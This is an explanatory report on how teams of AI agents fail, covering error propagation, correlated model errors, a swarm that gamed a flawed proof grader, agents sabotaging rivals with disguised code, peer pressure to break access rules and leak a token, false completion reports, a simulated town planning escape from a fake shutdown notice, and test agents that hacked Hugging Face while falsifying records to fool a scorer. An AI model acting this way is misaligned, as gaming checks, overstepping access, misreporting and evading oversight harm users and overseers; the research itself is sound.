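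In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose REPA, a method that uses the behaviour of individual agents to predict how vulnerable a team is before an error occurs. They run the same task twice, once normally and once with an error, and have a language model score how much each agent's input and output changed. They use many such pairs of runs to estimate how strongly each agent passes on a change. REPA then combines these estimates along the paths that messages take.

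Suppose, in a simplified version, that the buyer passes on 80% of a change, the checker 50% and the payment agent 90%. The predicted effect at the end of the chain is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of the original change. If the payment agent also reads the buyer's messages directly, that path adds to the total. The full method tracks four kinds of change, including factual errors and irrelevant material, and allows one kind to turn into another.

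Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six team designs and three Qwen models. They used a rank correlation (1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relationship) to measure how well its predictions ranked the set-ups from least to most affected. REPA averaged 0.84, while a direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original one without looking at the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for direct regression. The accuracy of its ranking also varied by subject, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten sets of questions. A company could use such a method to choose which agent to protect first, but not to estimate how often the team will fail. In one test, Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents only to the agent that REPA selected. Accuracy rose by an average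 of 19 percentage points, and the amount of text processed rose by 16%.

In the same experiments, an error did more damage when all the agents received it directly. When Yu and colleagues gave a factual error to a single agent, team accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points. When they put it in the input shared by all the agents, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. One mesh team went from 38% correct to 8%. An agent that still has the original documents can correct another agent's mistake, but no agent can do so if they have all read the same false document.

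### Team structure and error amplification

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. Teams whose members worked separately and then pooled their results amplified errors 17.2 times. A central coordinator that checked the members' work reduced this to 4.4 times.

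The figure of 17.2 for the separate teams measures what Kim, Gu and colleagues call "trace-level" error amplification, which refers to errors within the record of a run. A team can make many such errors and still complete the task, so the figure does not mean that the separate teams failed 17.2 times as often as a single agent. No failure rate can exceed 100%, so that ratio would be possible only if a single agent failed on less than 6% of its tasks. For an agent that solves 45% of its tasks, the highest possible ratio is 1.8.

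*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also shows that if agents make mistakes independently and one uncaught mistake spoils the result, a team of n agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent. The paper cites the 17.2 and 4.4 figures without disputing them, but under its assumptions a ratio of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. The cited figures and the paper's failure ratio should therefore not be treated as the same measure.

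Whether a team outperformed a single agent depended on the task. A coordinated team did 80.8% better on financial analysis, which is easy to divide up. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than 45% of the tasks. Since the total budget was fixed, each added agent left less for the others.

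Teams also fail without any planted error. Xie and colleagues summarise a study by Cemri and colleagues, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which analysed more than 1,600 traces and found 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

- problems with the system's design
- misalignment between agents
- failures to verify the work

Weak delegation and ambiguous instructions were common causes. In the purchasing team, an instruction to "handle the delivery" could leave the buyer and the checker each assuming the other had looked at the record. An error-injection experiment would miss this failure because neither agent starts with a false claim.

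### Why different models give the same wrong answer

Agents can make the same mistake without exchanging messages or reading the same false document, because their models may have learned the same thing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured such shared errors in two large collections of multiple-choice answers, one covering 71 models and the other 349.

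When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. With four options, three are wrong, so models choosing among those three at random would agree a third of the time. In the smaller collection, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. In the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

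If three agents vote and one picks the right answer while the other two pick different wrong answers, there is no majority, and the team can ask a person. If the other two pick the same wrong answer, that answer wins.

Models from the same company agreed on their errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often. A shared architecture added about 8 points in the larger collection. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim, Garg and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion about capable models, using a measure that also considers the probability a model gives to each answer. A team that buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore get models whose errors are less independent than it expects.

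Some of the agreement may come from the questions themselves. An exam question often has one especially tempting wrong answer, so even models with nothing in common would agree more than the third of the time expected from random guessing. If the official answer is itself mistaken, the best models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong together. The comparison with random guessing therefore probably overstates the effect of the models' shared training. The questions are less likely to explain the agreement between one pair of models, from the companies Google and Writer, which chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between these two models.

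Shared errors also make one model a poor judge of another. Kim, Garg and colleagues used a strong model's answers to mark the work of other models. The strong model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underestimated models stronger than itself because it did not recognise their correct answers. A checker that runs on the same model as the buyer has this weakness.

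The effect can extend across a whole market. In a simulation with real CVs, 20 firms each chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' interview decisions had been unrelated. Some of these applicants may have been rightly rejected because they were unsuited to the job. But if the models misjudge an applicant in the same way, applying to another firm helps little.

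### When every agent makes the same choice

Anthropic observed similar uniformity in choices that have no right answer. Agents that could write fiction on any subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission", both within runs and across them. When agents in a swarm were told to work together and each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have warned one another.

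The same uniformity can exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system that could process only a limited number. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

Checking the agents' facts would not have prevented this failure, because no agent needed a false belief for it to happen. Each had an incentive to get its own jobs accepted, and asking often might have worked well if only one agent had done it. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motives and on how readily the model cooperates. Computer networks resolve some collisions more simply, by having each machine wait a random time before trying again. This works even if all the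 machines run the same program.

### Lying informants and scattered facts

A group's accuracy also depends on whom its members believe. In Anthropic's test, an agent chose routes after hearing reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar as the scout whose reports contradicted the others'. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the correct route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

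Anthropic also tested the opposite problem, in which agents need to believe a colleague who disagrees with the rest. Suppose four agents are choosing between suppliers A and B. All of them know the same two facts in favour of A, and each also knows a different fact in favour of B. If the facts are equally important, each agent alone would choose A. Together they have two reasons for A and four for B, but they will discover this only if they share what they know and take what the others say seriously.

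In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts that everyone in a group shares point to the wrong option, and members must combine what each of them knows to find the better one. Anthropic gave groups of four agents 400 such problems per model, each with two options. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while the other models' groups chose it 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups' difficulty was in combining the evidence rather than evaluating it.

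General distrust would protect agents from the liar but make them do worse on the hidden profile. If agents ignored any claim that a second agent could not confirm, they would reject the scout's lies, but they would also reject all four facts in favour of supplier B, because only one agent knows each of them. If they believed every claim, they would choose supplier B but also follow the liar.

People deal with this by trusting some sources more than others. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from witnesses with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. It also found that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own interests and that agreement does not prove a claim, but the models did not reliably act on this without a reminder. For the purchasing team, a practical compromise is to let any agent raise a claim alone but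 require it to attach the original document, so that the others can check the evidence without relying on trust in the agent.

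## Cheating and sabotage in observed groups of agents

In most of the error-injection experiments, researchers planted the falsehoods. In September 2026, Google DeepMind described a swarm of agents that produced false mathematical proofs on their own, even though their instructions forbade cheating.

### False proofs in a swarm of 100 agents

*Import AI 472*, an issue of Clark's newsletter on AI research, summarises the case study by Paglieri and colleagues at DeepMind. The researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 71 problems, from simple ones to unproved conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, send one another private messages and read a shared library. Whenever an automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library. The researchers told the agents that proofs must be mathematically genuine and that attempts to get around the grader would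 earn no credit.

The swarm started at 11:18 and had solved 37 problems by 12:15. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the grader that let it prove a trivial statement and get credit for the real one. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, prover-theta recorded the trick in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs. Its false proofs went into the library like any others, and agents looking for good techniques studied them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved.

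Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Worked on genuine proofs until no problems were left |

Across the whole swarm, 14% of agents cheated, but this understates how tempting the flaw was because most agents never learned of it. Of the 38 that knew, 14 cheated (37%). The 37% may also be misleading, since the agents that found out first may already have been looking for shortcuts.

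Some agents wrote that they cheated because they had seen false proofs enter the library without penalty and concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. They were right, because only the flawed grader enforced it. The scoring also put honest agents at a disadvantage. Each problem went permanently to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof, so an agent could spend a long time on a genuine proof and lose the problem to a cheat. Several agents started cheating after this had happened to them repeatedly. One wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

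The agents therefore had an incentive to cheat, as the sellers in the pricing games had an incentive to collude, though here cheating broke an explicit rule. The episode resembles an information cascade more than a cartel. Some agents shared the method in messages, but the cheating agents were also competing for the remaining problems, and each accepted false proof gave the next agent more reason to think that cheating was safe.

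Agents in much smaller groups also broke rules when obeying them meant earning nothing. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes an experiment at Stanford and Georgia Tech in which pairs of agents were allowed to approve each other's work only after seeing a full log, which was too long to send. The pairs colluded to approve the work anyway in 94% of task sequences.

### Why the objections stopped nothing

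Nobody had asked the whistleblowers to police the swarm. Prover-beta examined the library, worked out what had happened and told three other agents. It then filed formal complaints and announced in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw could be exploited, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Others demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Even some agents that had converted to cheating suggested fixes for the grader.

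The complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run was over. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it, so they could only try to persuade others. They also had very little time. Prover-rho said in its public warning that all the problems had already been solved with the trick, so the warning came too late to save any of them.

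Paglieri and colleagues do not think repairing the grader would be enough, because agents can look for new flaws faster than people can close them. They cite Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared resources, and recommend graduated penalties and procedures for resolving disputes. They also oppose cutting off communication. The false proofs spread through the library, but prover-beta was also able to discover them there.

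It is encouraging that 24% of the swarm objected. In the real incidents that Anderson reviewed, he found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. However, one of the objectors, prover-phi, wrote that the problems had been planted to test the agents' alignment. According to The Next Web, DeepMind had set out to study collaboration, not cheating, but an agent that suspects a test may still behave better than it would at work. If several of the whistleblowers had the same suspicion, 24% is too high an estimate of how many agents would object in real work.

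### What a single swarm can show

The records of this run are good evidence of how cheating spread. They show that the false proofs entered the library first and that other agents then read and copied them. They also include what some of those agents wrote about their reasons. The final scores would have shown only that the swarm had solved 71 problems.

The same records are weak evidence of how often swarms cheat. If 100 agents had worked separately and 14 had cheated, a statistician could estimate the underlying rate at roughly 9% to 22%. That estimate assumes independence, but these agents copied one another, so the whole swarm counts as one observation. If prover-theta had never noticed the flaw, none might have cheated. With 200 problems instead of 71, more agents would have had time to find the false proofs and might have used them.

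The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke less likely. It doesn't say how many runs there were or whether the objections recurred as well as the cheating, so the percentages are best read as describing one run. The case study also doesn't establish how much each cause contributed. To find out whether the first-come rule led honest agents to cheat, for example, DeepMind would have to run several swarms with the rule and several without it.

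### Sabotage between agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic repeated its experiment with the three programming languages 120 times for each model, enough to compare models in that one situation. The three copies of the model had four hours, and only one copy's version of the program could be used in the end. Anthropic designed the test after seeing similar behaviour in real deployments but does not report how common such conflicts are.

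All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when each was following its own user's instructions. Some of the code they planted to sabotage one another could copy itself, and some agents disguised harmful code as another agent's work. A copy of Opus 4.8 shut down its rivals' processes with a script that it had given a random name and labelled a system health monitor. An engineer who relied on the names of files and processes could have blamed the wrong agent or missed the sabotage.

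Anthropic counts a conflict as settled by force if one agent locks the others out, by passivity if all but one give up, and by truce if all agree on a solution. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

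These outcomes make the newest model look more peaceful than it was. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force sooner.

A truce could also be a poor result for the users. In many successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide, which is what a manager would want. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, they settled the matter themselves with a contest for the fastest version of the program. The agent working in Rust, a programming language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The losers conceded and dropped their users' instructions. Anthropic counts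 this as a truce, although two users did not get the program they had asked for and nobody had consulted them.

### Teammates that change their minds

In both experiments, agents reacted to the behaviour of others, which the researchers did not control. Check Point, a security company, controlled that behaviour in an experiment published in October 2026. Laurmaa describes the design in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. An agent in a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. To obey the rule, it had to say it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, it read a board with messages from ten teammates. Check Point had written all the messages in advance, so it could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one feature at a time.

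In some runs, teammates urged the agent to open the folder. In others, they promised to obey the rule but later reported that they had changed their minds and opened the file. They gave no reason and did not ask the agent to do the same. The two series of runs had separate baselines.

| Series | What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing unusual | 33% |
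| First | Insisted that the restriction had been lifted | 11% |
| First | Argued that the benefits outweighed the costs | 9% |
| First | Asked for the return of a favour | 17% |
| First | One changed its mind | 48% |
| Main | None changed their minds | 44% |
| Main | Four changed their minds | 74% |
| Main | Eight changed their minds | 98% |

The teammates that insisted also claimed that several of them had already read the file, so hearing that others had broken the rule was not enough to persuade the agent. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like a sign of new information, whereas urging looks like pressure. This fits the theory of information cascades. The board also carried an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted, and this might reasonably have seemed confirmed when eight colleagues who had promised to obey then opened the folder. Some of the violations may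 therefore have come from a mistaken belief that the restriction had been lifted, rather than a wish to conform.

The agent's explanations did not help identify the cause. It broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had changed its position, but it never cited a teammate as the reason. About 90% of the time it gave no explanation, and otherwise it cited the unverified message. The teammates' influence is visible only when the conditions are compared, and an investigator with a single log from a real company could not make that comparison.

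Check Point tested one model, which Laurmaa does not name, and adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time. An agent that is nearly undecided is easy to sway either way, so the same messages might have much less effect on an agent that almost always obeys. Check Point also sells software that blocks such violations, and Laurmaa's article recommends it. In a further test, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones, which answers the objection that scripted teammates are unrealistic.

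Direct requests do work in other settings. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the company AE Studio in which coding agents had to repair a pricing program while keeping an access token secret. A forum of other agents offered the solution, but only to agents that handed over the token and ran an untrusted script. Agents gave up the token in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. Unlike Check Point's teammates, who offered only arguments, the forum agents had something the coding agents needed. Results also varied by model, with GPT-6.1-Sol refusing in all 50 of its trials.

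Only 8 of the 43 agents that handed over the token told their users without prompting, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Check Point's results suggest that asking agents why they did it would be less useful than asking them what happened.

Peer pressure can also combine with other pressures. Seoul Shinmun's *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026) reports on a study of six models by researchers at institutions including New York University Abu Dhabi and McGill University. The researchers varied whether a fellow agent advised skipping a safety procedure, whether the agent's memory contained earlier exceptions, and whether a superior told it to act first and get approval later. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of tasks with none of these pressures, 60.1% with two, and 50.3% with all three, so the effects are not additive.

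### False reports from agents with real tools

A false statement in an agent's memory can keep circulating long after the conversation in which it arose. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat service, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers used the agents for two weeks and tried to make them fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

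In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its machine showed otherwise. Some reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its email account, and she approved. Ash announced that the reset was complete, but it had cut off its own access to its mail without properly checking that the secret was gone.

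The researchers put the agents under pressure, but there is no indication in the study that the researchers asked for false reports. It is unclear whether the agents could see any evidence of failure when they reported success, so these cases could be mistakes rather than deception. The agents could edit their own memory files, so a false report might later mislead the agent that wrote it as well as its owner.

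Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and one clear example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Their set-up also did not follow the security advice for the software, whose developers did not intend it for several users at once. A company that followed the advice might see fewer failures.

### A false notice in eight simulated towns

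The New York company Emergence AI observed larger groups for 16 days. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight simulated towns with ten agents each. The towns began in the same state. In seven of them, all the agents ran on one model, and the eighth had a mixture of models. Agents needed credits to survive and could earn or steal them.

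On the fourth day, the researchers sent messages offering agents free credits for running a piece of code. One agent in the Gemini town identified the attack within minutes, but later imitated the attacker's style to trick other agents out of money. No town removed the malicious messages afterwards. Three agents in the Mistral town saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. An agent in the Gemini town tried to open the attacker's link 46 hours after the campaign ended.

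On the tenth day, the researchers posted a false notice in the town hall's name saying that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI projects, including the town. The agents reacted before anyone had checked the claim. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini town had passed a constitutional amendment in response, and later passed five more. Its agents also planned to escape to a nonexistent copy of their world.

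Only the DeepSeek town quickly refuted the notice, establishing after 2 hours and 45 minutes that there was no such law. But over the next five days, its agents referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, 56 of them from the agent that had published the refutation. That agent may have picked the error up again from the others, as the formula of Xie and colleagues allows, or from its own notes. Either way, the correction did not remove the original claim from everything the agents read.

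Each model had only one town, so we cannot tell how much of the difference between the Gemini and DeepSeek towns came from the models rather than chance. Emergence AI's main conclusion is that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of relying on the agents' judgement. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells systems built on the same principle. Qubit notes that the data are public, so other researchers can check them.

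An earlier Emergence experiment suggests that a model's conduct may depend on the other agents around it. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that Claude agents obeyed the rules in a town by themselves but committed theft and intimidation in a town shared with other models. This comparison also used only one town of each kind.

In the later experiment, the agents' messages became hard for people to follow. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that the researchers could not understand up to about 55% of messages in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, but almost always less than 5% in the Qwen and Mistral towns. Messages that people cannot understand are not necessarily meant to hide something. For example, the GPT agents used the phrase "clean null" 863 times, and it turned out to mean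 that an agent had looked for something and confirmed that it was not there.

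## Investigations of real incidents involving many agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to attack anyone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

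### How isolated agents found one another

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, using only that flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

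Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not reveal the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this applies to 30% to 40% of the test's programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. Some noticed that they shared an internal store of software packages with agents in other runs, and on the evening of 8 July one of them used it to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Most agents in the test never found this message board. OpenAI reports that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join it.

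### The motive for the attack

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not rely on this method because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag by an unintended route. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the check they expected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that this effort did not improve their scores.

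The belief was a systematic error. The agents had taken it from the same paper, so their agreement added no evidence. They could not easily correct the error because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer.

This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several reasons.

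| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that the group could share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the second motive and describes agents that tried to steal the solutions. Fortune (2026) also reported that the agents were looking for answers. The two motives are hard to separate because one record could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues also did not have time to check the classifications in detail.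 But many of the agents were already confident that their own task had no legitimate solution, so a search for answers is a less convincing explanation for their behavior.

### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to the successor.

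Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and assigned their peers to particular parts of it, so a monitor that removed the busiest coordinator would have left most of the organisation in place. Early on 12 July, many runs ended at once for unknown reasons. They included the runs of all eleven agents that the investigators' AI analysts had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. The loss of leaders, the loss of ordinary members and the attack's failure to reveal much about the scorer may each have contributed.

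Some agents risked their own tasks to help the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to run experiments that could ruin their attempts. One recruiter told a reluctant volunteer that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others, then added, "please honor commit". In the standard theory of cartels, members stay loyal because they benefit from it. But these volunteers had little to gain, though many thought they had little to lose either, since they expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway.

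The agents developed rules for managing what they shared. They posted HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a plan. These rules sometimes worked, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody replied. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could confirm who had sent them, although at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

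### Why agents joined an attack they recognised as out of scope

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. In the transcripts the investigators examined for this question, agents often acknowledged that they were doing something unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Check Point's experiment on peer pressure, the agent never cited its teammates as a reason for breaking the rule, but here some agents did.

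The agents were trying to pass a test, and no person instructed them to attack. But once they reached the board, they sent one another requests and assignments. They had been trained to work under a coordinating agent, so they may have treated a message from an unfamiliar agent as an instruction. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because Hugging Face was not its authorised target. Another agent replied "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

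A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. Adrien Carreira, a co-author of Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

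The investigators also searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person. They found between three and six, none of which did so. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no way to reach a human and did not look for one. In DeepMind's swarm, which had open channels, many agents objected to the cheating. The channels may explain some of the difference, but the agents also ran on different models. In addition, most of OpenAI's agents reached the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat.

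### Tracing messages to their authors

The investigators had about 1,300 traces, which included the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments of roughly 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were separate messages.

To find out how much of the activity these traces covered, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI analyst search for the author of each. It found the exact action that had posted 93 of them. For another six, it found the probable author, or the agent whose script had probably sent the message, but not the action. One had no identifiable author. With a sample of 100, the true share with an identifiable author could be as low as about 95%. This is a good result for a board where any agent could post under any name. It was possible only because OpenAI had kept a separate record of what each agent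 did.

The investigators made three visits. On the first two, they worked with at most 285 traces, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered about 30% of the relevant activity. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They didn't discover that some agents had falsified their own records until the third visit, when they had nearly all the traces.

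### Falsified records

In at least 96 traces, or about 7%, an agent had falsified tool results. In one, the agent appeared to run a simple command, but the recorded output was text it had planted. Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. The true share is probably higher, because their search missed several cases they knew about, including one by the agent that had started the board. They also cannot rule out better falsifications that left no sign, though they would have expected to see some of intermediate quality if agents had progressed that far.

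The agents wanted to mislead the automated scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people, such as harmless descriptions attached to malicious changes in Hugging Face's code. The agents wrote openly about their plans to cheat, and a search for attempts to disguise this reasoning found none. Some seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning. Investigators may learn less from the reasoning of agents that expect someone to check it.

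### AI analysts that made mistakes

Many of the traces were millions of words or word fragments long, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. These agents produced more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for some time and expect that others remain.

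The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Many of those agents were taking part in the attack.

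GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the analysts may have shared some of the attackers' blind spots. The investigators found no case of an analyst lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed one. Anderson recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents they check, ideally one from a different family. The figure of 700 attackers also comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the traces, so it is less certain than the number of messages, which the investigators counted mainly with fixed text rules.

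### What OpenAI agreed to let the investigators examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed to their behaviour.

The agreement excluded several questions that matter for judging the risk:

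- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were adequate

It also excluded the extent of the security breach and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and they could not question the research model that had driven the attack.

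OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings. Their account of what these agents did over several days is well supported, but it is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way.

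### OpenAI's account of the warnings and causes

OpenAI's own account, published the same day, 26 August, covers some of the excluded questions. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note in the package store asking others for a missing file. Later that month, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

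After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the package store, which also erased the messages. The managers handling the response did not realise how significant the message board was, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The earlier failure was partly one of interpretation, because staff had seen the board but treated the episode as a security fault.

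OpenAI detected the later activity through an alert about unusual account activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server name in its records.

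OpenAI reports that cheating increased during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded it. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also became more common. OpenAI found these patterns with monitors it had improved using lessons from the incident, so the results do not show that its earlier monitors would have found them in time.

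OpenAI also argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have made such an attack much less likely. In its preliminary tests, using those products' instructions and software made agents less likely to compromise outside systems, by a factor of up to 100 or more. An automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. OpenAI ran these tests on its own safeguards, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess them.

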